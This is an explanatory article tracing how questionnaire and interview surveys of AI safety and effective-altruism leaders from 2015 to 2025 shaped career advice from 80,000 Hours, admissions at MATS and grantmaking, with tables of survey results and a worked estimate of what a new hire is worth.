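# How surveys of AI safety leaders shaped career advice, training programs and grants

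## Who surveys AI safety employers and who acts on the answers

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Its employers are nonprofits, university groups, governance institutes and the safety teams of AI companies. In *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, 80,000 Hours (2026) put the number of people working on the problem at only a few thousand. For about a decade, career advisers, training programs and conference organizers have asked the people who run or hire for these employers which staff they lack. A talent-needs survey is any such inquiry, by questionnaire or interview. Respondents are "leaders" in a loose sense that includes founders, directors, team leads, hiring managers and some funders. A reported gap is a shortage as they describe it, which may differ from the number of people they would actually hire.

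The practice of surveying AI safety employers came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing the most good through donations or choice of career. In 2015 Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston asked 15 leaders of EA organizations which staff they most needed. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, summarized the answers that November in its article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. The staff they needed already included AI safety researchers and operations staff, who run finance, hiring, events, legal matters and daily administration.

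### The organizations

80,000 Hours began in 2011, when Todd and William MacAskill were thinking about their own careers after Oxford. It is funded by donations and, according to its website, gives all its advice free through articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. It also headhunts for employers. In *Work with us*, 80,000 Hours counts more than 10 million people who have read its work and more than 3,000 who have reported significantly changing their career plans because of it.

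The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs effective altruism's main conferences and online forum, and convenes smaller meetings of leaders. Many survey respondents come from these meetings. The research organization Rethink Priorities, together with CEA and 80,000 Hours, ran the survey for one such meeting, the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum.

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, runs a temporary fellowship in which established researchers mentor people new to AI safety research. Participants hope to move into a job in the field afterward. The fellowship also provides financial support and a community, according to MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager*.

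Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Gertler 2025, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*), is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It likely provides well over half of philanthropic money for the field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what people in the field had published about hiring over the previous three years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025 that Coefficient Giving had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare.

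The Long-Term Future Fund, which also grew out of EA, is much smaller. It funds work on risks to humanity's long-run future, and many of its grants go to individuals who want to study, retrain or do independent research. It has also had staffing trouble. The same overview cites a 2023 account by Asya Bergal, who described the fund as short of capacity, partly because its managers left quickly.

Of these five, 80,000 Hours and MATS both run surveys and act on them. 80,000 Hours turns the answers into advice, and MATS uses them to decide whom to admit and how to train them. CEA mostly runs surveys, while Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund act on the answers by choosing which courses, fellowships and individual retraining plans to fund. These roles overlap. Open Philanthropy staff were among the recipients of a 2023 questionnaire, and MATS, which Coefficient Giving helps fund,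 interviews funders about the field's needs. MATS is also a growing employer, and its *Recruiting Lead* set out a plan to fill more than 40 full-time positions within a year.

This overlap affects how far to trust the answers. A program that trains researchers has an interest in hearing that employers want trained researchers. But MATS also published unflattering findings from John Teichman's late-2025 interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, including the complaint that three-month fellowships are often too short to show who can work independently. The small number of sources is probably a bigger problem. The 2026 overview includes a warning that most of its material came from a handful of people and organizations, above all MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd.

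The surveys of 2017 to 2019 went to leaders of EA organizations in general, including groups working on AI safety, global health, animal welfare and the growth of the movement itself. Their averages can misstate what AI safety employers lacked, because needs differed between causes. Todd wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) that global health was significantly shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI. Surveys confined to AI safety came later. In 2023, for example, the organizers of the Meta Coordination Forum sent a questionnaire to 54 AI safety experts, of whom 19 replied.

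### What "talent-constrained" means

Leaders and advisers often sum up the answers by calling an organization talent-constrained, meaning that a lack of suitable staff holds it back more than a lack of money. In a 2015 article, Todd gave a more precise definition that applies to a whole cause and to one type of worker at a time. A cause is constrained by a type of worker when one more paid worker of that type would bring much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary.

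He suggested measuring this by asking leaders how they would trade money against hires. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. Such figures measure how much a leader values a person, but not whether a post is open.

By 2018 Todd thought the phrase had misled people. He offered a narrower definition, under which an organization is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give (working elsewhere for high pay and donating). He pointed out that even this definition has an odd consequence. If one organization needs a chief operating officer, another needs a community organizer, and each hire would add equal value,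 the second looks more talent-constrained only because community organizers could not earn as much elsewhere.

A severe talent shortage does not make a job easy to get. Employers often struggle to hire because they want a rare combination of skills. Todd estimated that employers usually accept 1 to 10 percent of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would still reject at least 70 percent.

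Several organizations in the 2018 survey said they were short of neither people nor money. Todd suggested that a lack of management time or unsettled plans might be holding them back. Both affect an organization's capacity to absorb staff, meaning how many new people it can select, train and supervise in a given time. By 2020, according to the EA Forum wiki page *Constraints on effective altruism*, he argued that the movement was no longer short of talent in general but lacked specific skills and the organizational capacity to train people.

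*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) covers MATS's first round of interviews, 31 of them in early 2024. (The first author uses a pseudonym.) In the discussion below the report, one author estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. On that rough estimate, an organization that wants 50 more researchers but has no spare managers must first find five to ten managers, and until it does, it can report a large gap while hiring almost nobody.

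### From an answer to a hire

Employers who report a skills gap tend to have the next year or so in mind, Todd noted, whereas someone choosing which skills to build is planning for perhaps five to 20 years. The 2018 survey therefore added a question about needs over five years. Longer forecasts may not be reliable, though, since yams and colleagues found that their interviewees' predictions did not consistently agree. Writing up the answers then takes some months. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), published in September, reports the results of a survey that Barnes and Todd had carried out "a few months ago".

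Next an adviser or a training program repeats the answer, which takes little time. In January 2026 Kidd told 80,000 Hours that AI safety lacked research managers, executives, founders and experienced mid-career staff, and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) passed this on to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers. Detail can get lost at this step. Todd complained that the phrase "talent gaps" made it sound as if any generally able person could help, when the shortage was of people with a particular set of skills.

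Retraining adds further delay. According to yams and colleagues, the skills for a meaningful contribution to AI safety research usually take years to build. The research phase of MATS lasted ten weeks, so the program looked for applicants who were already 90 percent of the way there. An experimental researcher from outside the field could need six months or more of further training, while managers and communicators could often move into the field with little prior exposure to AI safety. For policy jobs, Barnes relayed an estimate of one to three years of general policy experience.

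Applicants often start with a fellowship. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships admit fewer than 3 percent of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete one in 2026. Both figures are provisional because they rest on a count that its compiler had not yet published. If the second is roughly right, one year's fellows would nearly equal the whole workforce, on some readings of the estimate that it numbers "a few thousand".

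Finally, an organization has to choose among the applicants and supervise the people it hires. Senior researchers are scarce, and each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. An organization that lacks supervisors cannot quickly train more, because juniors need years to become senior. Teichman's interviewees responded by hiring people who needed almost no supervision and by relying on recommendations from colleagues who had worked with the candidate. Funders face similar limits on growth. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. The compiler of the 2026 overview guessed that faster growth might lower quality, though neither funder had said so.

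Even on a fast schedule, about a year passes between an employer answering a survey and someone who retrained in response first applying for a permanent job. Publishing the survey takes a few months, followed by six months of study and a ten-week fellowship. If the answer was about the coming year, that person will usually enter the job market after the year has ended, which is one way a shortage can turn into a surplus.

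### Four tests of influence

Advisers, programs and funders often do what leaders have asked for. That alone does not show that a survey moved them, since they talk to the same leaders all year and read the same news. Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Citation. The decision-maker names the survey as a reason. A missing citation does not rule influence out, because people also absorb what they hear in conversation.
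2. Timing. The decision-maker had the answers before making the decision.
3. Departure. The decision broke with earlier practice. A program that goes on doing what it did before may simply have found a survey that agreed with it.
4. Rival causes. No other cause explains the decision as well.

The hardest part of tracing a change to the surveys is ruling out other causes, such as new money or a change of strategy. Todd traced much of the demand for staff to large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, that arrived from 2014 onward. The same money could pay for larger training programs regardless of the survey results. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in 2025 to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most human work, it justified the decision by the importance of the transition to such AI. That decision could explain an increase in its AI safety advice after that date without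 any influence from surveys.

If a decision meets all four tests, that is good evidence that a survey shaped it. Citation and timing alone show only that the decision-maker knew the answers and thought them worth mentioning. The tests don't show whether anyone got a job because of the decision.

MATS's response to its 2024 interviews is a useful case because yams and colleagues listed the program's existing plans separately from what it had learned. They sorted researchers into three types: Iterators, who run experiments quickly; Connectors, who link theory to experiment and open new lines of research; and Amplifiers, who mainly manage and communicate. Most employers wanted Iterators, and growing ones also wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors, although many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS. The report's main recommendation for MATS was to favor Iterators in admissions.

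That recommendation passes on citation, since the report presents it as a lesson of the interviews, and on timing. A cut in the number of optional seminars fails on timing because MATS had already committed to it. It is harder to judge whether the recommendation departed from earlier practice. "Tilt toward" implies a change, but the report doesn't give the earlier mix of fellows for comparison. Other causes could also explain the recommendation. Iterators were easier to identify, train and place, which would be reason enough for a ten-week program to prefer them. Funders also wanted proposals within established lines of research, and Open Philanthropy was one of MATS's donors. The interviews probably informed the plan, but they may only have confirmed it.

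About 18 months after the report came out, Kidd cited the same interviews on the podcast Into AI Safety as grounds for recruiting more Amplifiers. The report supports this, since it described Amplifiers as in demand and in short supply. But its first recommendation was Iterators, so someone who knew the survey only from the podcast would have come away with a different priority.

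## What leaders said they needed, 2017 to 2025

Each year from 2017 to 2019, organizers asked leaders nearly the same question about which skills their own organization and the EA movement as a whole would need more of. From 2023 on, most surveys went to AI safety specialists instead of leaders from across EA, and each set of organizers wrote new questions. Differences between earlier and later answers can therefore reflect changes in the field, the respondents or the wording.

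### The leaders' surveys of 2017 to 2019

80,000 Hours collected most of its 2017 survey answers in August at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland, California. Thirty-eight people replied, 86 percent of those asked. According to 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), the most popular item combined good calibration (being as sure of things as the evidence warrants), wide knowledge and a sense of what is important, with 41 mentions across two survey questions. Managers and generalist researchers (people who can investigate many kinds of question) had 33 each. Government and policy experts had 29, and operations staff and machine-learning experts had 23 each.

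80,000 Hours repeated the exercise in June 2018 with 37 people, about two-thirds of those it approached. Each could pick up to six skills that their organization would need over the next five years, and up to six for the movement. Operations now came first with 41 mentions, followed by management with 37 and generalist researchers with 33, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Government and policy experts had 30 mentions, as did machine-learning and AI experts. The drive to work out the right priorities had 25, and founder skills had 23. Philosophers came last with two, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a glut of philosophy graduates in the movement.

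These totals combine what respondents wanted for their own organizations with what they thought the wider movement needed. Operations had 20 mentions for respondents' own organizations and 21 for the movement. Government and policy experts had 7 and 23, which means few respondents expected to employ them. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted EA members to enter government, join outside policy groups or found new ones. AI expertise had 11 mentions for respondents' own organizations and 19 for the movement. Only five of the 37 respondents came from the listed organizations that worked mainly on AI: AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and OpenAI. At least 14 of the 19 people who wanted more AI experts for the movement therefore worked somewhere else.

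Leaders most often named general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgment as the deciding factors in their actual hiring choices. Specific skills mattered less than 80,000 Hours had expected. A job seeker who read only the skills ranking might have overestimated the value of a course in operations or machine learning.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the 2018 respondents rated their organizations 2.8 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint. The 2017 scores were about the same (2.5 and 1.2 according to the 2017 article, 2.6 and 1.1 according to the 2018 article). In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked how much more good an organization would do with twice the funding or with an applicant pool twice as good. The average answers, weighted by budget, were 28 percent more good with the funding and 49 percent more with the applicants.

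Even if money was plentiful, raising pay might not have helped much. One respondent in 2017 guessed that a 50 percent raise would increase hiring by about 10 percent and total costs by about 30 percent, because existing staff would have to get the raise too. Another thought there were hardly any qualified people. A third said that enough people could eventually do the work, but that the difficulty was in coming to trust them and training them, which was not an option on the survey's checklist.

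80,000 Hours also asked leaders how much money would make them indifferent to a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or for anyone else, for three years. In 2018 the median was $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one, up from $250,000 and $1 million a year earlier. The averages fell, the senior one from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. One in ten respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and one in ten at $20 million or more. With only 27 answers, spread this widely, the tripling of the senior median is weak evidence that anything had changed, and 80,000 Hours later told readers not to rely on the results. The figures also concern people whom an organization had already chosen and trained, so they are a poor guide to the value of the next applicant.

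In a separate question about people outside their own organizations, respondents estimated how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add one person to the community who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, against $1.43 million for someone able to join an AI strategy team. 80,000 Hours warned that some respondents may have weighed the payment against Open Philanthropy's spending on similar work that year, and others against its last dollar, perhaps spent on global health decades later. The $2.5 million figure was also for someone who could already get hired, not for someone who only wanted to become a safety researcher.

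Leaders also wanted people soon. 80,000 Hours asked them to weigh their last good hire against two equally able people arriving some years later. The median respondent was indifferent when the delay was two years, and so valued a suitable person arriving in two years half as much as one arriving now. Some respondents misread the question and ignored the second person because they had only one post to fill. Still, the result weakens the case for advising a long period of retraining.

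In the summer of 2019 CEA and 80,000 Hours sent a similar questionnaire to 56 people invited to the Leaders Forum, and 33 replied. CEA's summary describes answers much like those of 2018, with high demand for management, research, prioritization and government expertise. The exception was operations, which ranked sixth, with 16 fewer mentions than in 2018 after CEA scaled the earlier counts to fit the smaller group. CEA suggested that the movement had begun to close the gap. But more respondents named operations as a need of their own organization than as a need of the movement, so some may have assumed that everyone else had solved the problem.

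Mentions of web development fell by five in the same comparison. There were only six in 2018, although 80,000 Hours recalled significant demand for web developers as recently as 2016.

Respondents to the 2019 survey could also name constraints other than people and money, and they mentioned management and onboarding capacity far more often than anything else. One said their organization could have hired more researchers if it had been able to supervise them better. Another worried about overwhelming new managers. A third said that training people for new kinds of work held the organization back much more than any lack of good candidates. The supervision problem that dominated MATS's 2025 interviews had thus already appeared in the comments on the 2019 ranking.

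### Surveys of the AI safety field, 2023 to 2024

The 2023 questionnaire for the Meta Coordination Forum was narrower. Of its 19 respondents, eight worked only on technical research, eight only on governance and three on both. Justen, Base and Li, the CEA staff who analyzed it, cautioned that the answers reflect the views of AI safety experts whom experienced CEA employees know well, and that respondents filled in the form quickly.

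Justen and colleagues asked respondents which groups should receive more outreach about AI safety, given how hard each group is to reach. Information security experts ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science, then promising PhD students in machine learning. Governance specialists put current policymakers second, while technical specialists ranked the PhD students equal to the security experts. In written answers, many respondents wanted people with seniority and expertise that outsiders would recognize, such as senior machine learning researchers and policymakers with technical training.

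The 2018 list of 23 kinds of skill included software development and web development but not information security. Its sudden appearance at the top may reflect a new need, or it may equally reflect which skills the organizers thought to include.

Interviews in 2023 with a small number of people hiring for AI governance found that research institutes, policy think tanks and AI companies all wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals for governments or companies. There were more chances than before to get such proposals adopted, but few candidates could both judge whether a policy was worth having and work out who would have to do what to carry it out. The interviewees were describing people they would probably look for in their next hiring round, and few were announcing vacancies.

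The fullest account of needs in technical research came from interviews MATS conducted in winter and spring 2024. Interviewers yams, Jones and colleagues spoke with 31 anonymous researchers, organization leaders, funders and policy experts for 30 minutes to two hours each. The needs the interviewees reported fall under MATS's three types: Connectors, who use theory to start new lines of research; Iterators, who run many experiments and let each result guide the next; and Amplifiers, who know enough to do research but contribute most by managing or communicating it.

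Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted Iterators first, to work through a backlog of experiments, and Amplifiers second. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first. Most of them had formed around one Connector's idea and had little need for another Connector, and their founders could usually handle the management. At around 20 staff, founders could no longer do so, and organizations of ten to 30 people put Amplifiers ahead of Iterators. Academics wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies did.

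In the discussion below the report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. One of the report's authors answered that the report and the objection could both be right, since a manager might be worth two and a half to five employees, but a team needs fewer managers than researchers. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Counting the people needed therefore favors Iterators, even when a team can't make its next hire for lack of a manager.

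Another reader compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Employers report on the jobs they have, and they have no reason to ask for someone who would start a rival organization or a new field of research. The author conceded that the report had deliberately said little about founders.

The Forum's 2024 survey again covered EA as a whole. Rethink Priorities received 25 responses from attendees, plus seven to a shorter version that it and CEA sent to about 100 other organizations. Attendees rated, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0. Management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also rated highly, while many technical skills scored lower. These ratings are weak evidence about AI safety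 research, because the organizers had chosen attendees partly with EA's brand and funding in mind, and some attendees worked in communications and fundraising.

Rethink Priorities also improved on the old question about the worth of a hire by asking leaders how much money would make them equally willing to hire the runner-up instead of their favorite applicant. The averages were $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. To leave the post empty, leaders would have wanted $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. These sums are far smaller than the 2018 averages, but the old question asked about an existing employee who would stop working for anyone for three years and would not be replaced.

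The value of a second-choice candidate matters more to most job seekers. The median leader valued a junior one at $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be roughly what a hire costs once taxes, administration and managers' time are included. If so, an organization could badly want its first choice and still gain almost nothing by hiring its second. The figures are rough, because attendees had half an hour for the whole survey and two wrote afterward that they had felt rushed.

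### The shortage of people who can supervise

By late 2025 the emphasis in AI safety had moved from researchers to the people who lead them. MATS published a synthesis of Teichman's 23 interviews, few of which were with people in governance, and it included no quantitative analysis. Its main conclusion was that a shortage of senior supervisors limited hiring at technical organizations even where money was available. Some large organizations instead had people free to supervise but could not get approval for more posts.

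Interviewees most wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, set the scope of a project and decide what to do next without constant guidance. They also considered it the hardest skill to teach. For governance work, they most often said they lacked people with direct experience of government, who knew how agencies, Congress and political timing worked in practice.

The change since 2024 was partly a matter of degree. Employers in 2025 still preferred Iterators for current technical work, and MATS had begun its 2024 interviews to check an already common claim that AI safety lacked research leadership above all. yams and colleagues then judged the claim somewhat accurate, mainly for middle-sized organizations. Growth alone could have made it true of more organizations. Fellowships were supplying more juniors, and if organizations need managers once they reach about 20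 people, many growing organizations will run short of managers at about the same time.

The two reports point to different remedies, however. In 2024 the growing organizations mostly lacked managers with good social skills and some familiarity with AI safety, whom they could often recruit from other fields. Teichman's interviewees lacked people who could judge and guide research. Someone who has run teams elsewhere can take over hiring, planning and staff problems, but cannot tell a junior researcher which experiment is worth running. An organization that treats the two shortages as one may hire a manager and still be unable to take on more researchers.

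Interviewees said that AI tools added to the pressure. Senior engineers used the tools better because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and produced work that someone else had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, juniors will lose some of the work they learn from while the field is short of seniors.

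BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, heard something similar from more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. According to its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, they struggled most to find people who could take charge of work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A few impressive projects could make up for a lack of experience. These criteria are more open to newcomers than a demand for senior staff would be, but they still exclude anyone who needs close guidance.

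### What stayed the same and what reversed

The table lists the surveys in order, including the 2025 survey by Barnes and Todd, which partly covered how applicants could build skills.

| Date | Survey | Respondents | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 80,000 Hours | 38 EA leaders (86% response) | Skills needed by own organization and by EA | Calibration and judgment; generalist researchers; management |
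| June 2018 | 80,000 Hours | 37 EA leaders (about two-thirds response) | Up to six skills needed over five years, for each | Operations; management; generalist researchers |
| Summer 2019 | CEA and 80,000 Hours | 33 of 56 invitees to the Leaders Forum | As in 2018 | Management, research, prioritization, government expertise; operations sixth |
| 2023 | Justen and colleagues | 19 of 54 AI safety experts | Groups that should receive more outreach | Information security experts; academics and PhD students in machine learning |
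| 2023 | Interviews on AI governance hiring | A small number of people hiring | Kinds of staff wanted | People who can develop concrete policies |
| Early 2024 | yams and colleagues, for MATS | 31 interviewees | Staff needs in technical AI safety | Iterators; Amplifiers at growing organizations |
| 2024 | Rethink Priorities | 25 Forum attendees, plus 7 people elsewhere | Value of skills to EA over five years, from 1 to 7 | Leadership and strategy (6.8); management; policy; media |
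| 2025 | Barnes and Todd | 38 people running AI safety organizations | Hiring plans, ways to build skills, rarest qualities | A few training programs recommended repeatedly |
| Late 2025 | MATS | 23 interviewees | Staff needs, hiring limits and skills gaps | Senior researchers who can supervise; Iterators for current work |

Management was in demand throughout, at first as one item on a checklist and later because it determined how many other people an employer could take on. Leaders also kept asking for government and policy experts. They named this need for the movement most often, or tied for most often, in both 2017 and 2018, with 23 mentions each year, and it scored highly again in 2024. Philosophers came last in all three surveys that report a rating or a count for them.

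The 2017 and 2018 surveys produced similar rankings, which is good evidence of what the respondents believed but weaker evidence that the shortages were real. Much the same small group answered both times, since the organizers used the same meeting and wrote to the previous year's participants to fill gaps. 80,000 Hours itself suspected that some people had read the earlier results before answering, but it still gave the similarity too much weight when it took it as a reason for more confidence in the results.

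Demand for operations staff rose from 23 mentions to 41 and then fell to about 25 on CEA's adjusted scale, all within two years. In 2018 leaders had been naming needs for the next five years, so either organizations filled the gap very quickly or the answers described that summer's difficulties. Demand for connectors may now rise. Few employers wanted them in 2024, but most of the technical organizations in Teichman's interviews expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Those organizations were not yet hiring accordingly.

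A reader of the 2025 report asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 one had held up, noting that jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear. Its author replied that MATS had not explicitly assessed this. His impression was that the three types were still sound but the emphasis was shifting, and he suggested looking again in two years.

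## How 80,000 Hours used the answers in its career advice

80,000 Hours began telling readers to fill talent gaps nearly two years before its first formal survey of leaders, so that advice cannot have come from the surveys. The surveys do help to explain some later changes to the advice, and they also led to a misunderstanding that 80,000 Hours spent much of late 2018 trying to correct.

### Advice that came before the surveys

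In his November 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd argued that effective altruism focused too much on money. Many members had joined through organizations that recommend charities and tended to ask how they could donate more. Todd wanted fewer of them to earn to give and more to learn the skills for direct work, in which people work on a problem themselves.

AI safety was one of Todd's main examples. Two research centers, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had recently raised large grants and might not find enough good researchers to spend them on. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy funders who would pay for safety researchers, but he believed there were too few researchers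 to fund. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested.

He expected the imbalance to grow. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, and Open Philanthropy seemed to be planning to increase its giving from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of skilled people as fast.

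Leaders' answers supplied only part of this argument. Todd also cited interviews by Sören Mindermann and 2013 remarks by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, alongside Alterman and Heston's poll of 15 leaders. The article therefore passes the tests of citation and timing, and its call for less earning to give was a clear departure. It does badly on the test of rival causes, because the recent grants and the forecast of future giving would have led to much the same conclusion without the poll. Leaders had more influence on the article's lists of needed staff. 80,000 Hours also stood to gain from the conclusion. Todd wrote that filling talent gaps would require better ways of coordinating people, and that 80,000 Hours could play a major role in this.

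Todd acknowledged that anyone can help fill a funding gap, while each talent gap suits only people with a particular skill, a drawback that later caused trouble. He gave this as a reason the movement had started with money, but did not warn job seekers about it.

The next call was for AI strategists, who study large questions such as whether a few actors or many should control powerful AI. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, about how to enter the field. The interview came out on June 6, 2017, to accompany Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, in which he argued that policy was as important as technical safety research and had become more neglected. He estimated that less than 10 percent of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems of the future.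 He also thought the work was urgent, because solutions could take a long time to carry out and nobody could rule out sudden advances.

The 2017 survey can't have prompted the call, because 80,000 Hours had published it two months earlier. Leaders agreed with the advice that August, when they put government and policy experts at or near the top of the movement's needs. They may still have influenced the guide earlier, since Alterman and Heston's 2015 poll had found that people with knowledge of the policy world were among those needs.

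Brundage's argument was about how much the work mattered, and there were few places to do it. He told Wiblin that the field had high-level principles but nothing very actionable, and his nearly complete list of places for long-term policy research had eight entries, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Some employers did have vacancies. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a forum post from around the same time, mentions that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was hiring for its AI program. But *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an undated career profile on the EA Forum, reports that until shortly before it appeared, researchers had found it very hard to enter the field unless they could quickly become one of roughly its 30 best people. Mentors and open positions were still scarce, so readers who took "desperate need" as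 a description of the job market would have been badly misled.

### What the 2018 survey changed

In its October 2018 survey report, 80,000 Hours wrote that the results "help to inform our recommendations about the highest impact career paths available." Its top recommendations were its "priority paths", careers in which it thought the right people could do an especially large amount of good. When it announced the article describing these paths, it said there were ten, along with five broader categories that should contain at least one good option for almost all graduates.

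The statement satisfies the citation test, but it is hard to find a path that the survey added or removed. In the June questionnaire, leaders estimated what it would be worth to have another person able to enter AI strategy research, technical AI safety research or one of several other careers. 80,000 Hours chose those careers because they were already among its priority paths, and it described the results as "consistent with our view" that people should enter a priority path as soon as they could. The 2017 survey might have shaped the list earlier, but 80,000 Hours was already recommending AI policy before leaders gave the answers that would have supported it. The evidence shows at most that the surveys made 80,000 Hours more confident in the paths it had chosen.

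The answers had a stronger effect on which readers 80,000 Hours wrote for. Leaders were asked in both surveys which of five stages of involvement in the movement, from first contact to doing more good as a dedicated full-time worker, was the main bottleneck. In both years, they most wanted moderately engaged people to become dedicated, and next wanted dedicated people to accomplish more, for example through better training. 80,000 Hours had previously thought that one of the first three stages might be the bottleneck. Over the year before the 2018 report, it moved its material toward the last two stages, citing its agreement with the leaders.

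This change meets the tests of citation, timing and departure. Other causes are harder to rule out because 80,000 Hours was partly surveying its own staff. Three of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked there, more than at any other named organization except Open Philanthropy. The answers also depended on who was asked. When 80,000 Hours put the question to nine people at animal welfare and poverty organizations, they placed the bottleneck earlier, at getting people interested and helping them take first steps.

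The shift also made misleading messages more harmful. Reading too much into a survey may lead a newcomer to effective altruism to donate to the wrong fund, but it may lead someone about to change careers to leave a good job.

### The value of a past hire and of the next one

The values that leaders put on recent hires were the figures most likely to mislead such a reader. The median for a junior hire was $450,000 over three years. Critics found this puzzling because organizations that valued junior staff so highly should have been hiring fast, yet most grew slowly and turned away applicants who looked qualified.

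80,000 Hours answered that its question covered existing staff, whereas an organization still has to find, train and come to trust a new hire. Searching takes senior staff away from making grants and meeting officials. New staff often cannot do high-stakes work without months of supervision, and a substantial fraction do not stay. Small organizations that limit their growth have only a few places a year, so they value the very best applicant highly and reject many good ones. By 80,000 Hours' rough count, the surveyed organizations had hired 30 to 50 people in the previous year. A leader with no good use for more donations would also have given a high dollar figure for an employee, even without valuing that person more.

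A worked example shows how much the distinction matters. The expected value of the next hire is

(chance of success × value of a successful hire) − cost of searching − cost of training.

If a successful junior hire is worth $450,000 over three years, that is $12,500 a month. An 80,000 Hours staff member suggested that finding someone takes about a month of senior time, and that a senior month is worth about five junior ones, which puts the cost of searching at $62,500. If, purely for illustration, training takes two more senior months ($125,000) and one hire in three fails and contributes nothing, the expected value of a hire is $300,000 before these costs and $112,500 after them, a quarter of the original figure.

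| Who is deciding | What still lies ahead | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained employee thinking of leaving | Nothing | $450,000 |
| Applicant with an offer | Training and the risk of failure | $175,000 |
| Organization thinking of opening a post | Search, training and the risk of failure | $112,500 |

Suppose someone could instead earn to give, donating $50,000 a year, or $150,000 over the three years. By the survey figure, the job looks three times as good as donating. On the assumptions above, it is slightly better than donating for someone who already has an offer, and worse for someone whose application would only be the start of a search. 80,000 Hours thought the figures were most relevant to people with an offer, but too high even for them.

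The result depends heavily on the failure rate. At these costs, hiring breaks even when about 42 percent of new hires succeed. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discuss a recruitment round in which Open Philanthropy gave 12 people trials of about three to six months and hired five, also 42 percent. The comparison is loose because people do some useful work during a trial and Open Philanthropy's costs may have been quite different. Todd thought the round showed that Open Philanthropy could still use more people who could start work with little training.

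People disagreed about how much to subtract. The staff member who suggested a month of senior time counted only the search, which reduces the value of a junior hire by 14 percent, to $387,500. One critic thought the deduction should be far larger, because managers could spend the same time on something else. If a new hire would produce $1 million of value and the best alternative use of the managers' time would produce $950,000, hiring adds only $50,000, and the applicant gives up whatever she would have earned and donated elsewhere. 80,000 Hours replied that donations often pay for new staff as well, so a deduction for hiring applies to earning to give too. The critic answered that organizations already growing as fast as they could would spend extra money on other things, such as higher salaries or advertising.

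Each side had a point. If a donation would pay for a new post, both options involve hiring costs. But the surveyed organizations had reported that a lack of people held them back more than a lack of money, so an extra donation was less likely to pay for a post they could not otherwise afford.

### Critics, and the nine misconceptions

Critics on the EA Forum objected to the messaging as well as the arithmetic. One argued that large sums for recent hires, alongside general talk of talent gaps, would push readers to apply and retrain for a small number of jobs. Another pointed out that "talent-constrained" sounds similar to "funding-constrained", but an organization short of money can use more of it, whereas these organizations were turning down people who wanted to work for them. A third imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who reads that the movement's employers want able people,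 concludes that she is one, gives up a promising career and spends a long, discouraging period applying without success.

One critic feared that frustrated candidates would leave the movement and that their friends would not bother to apply. Recommendations also changed often, so people who had followed earlier ones could find that others no longer approved of their careers. This gave everyone a reason to distrust the next recommendation.

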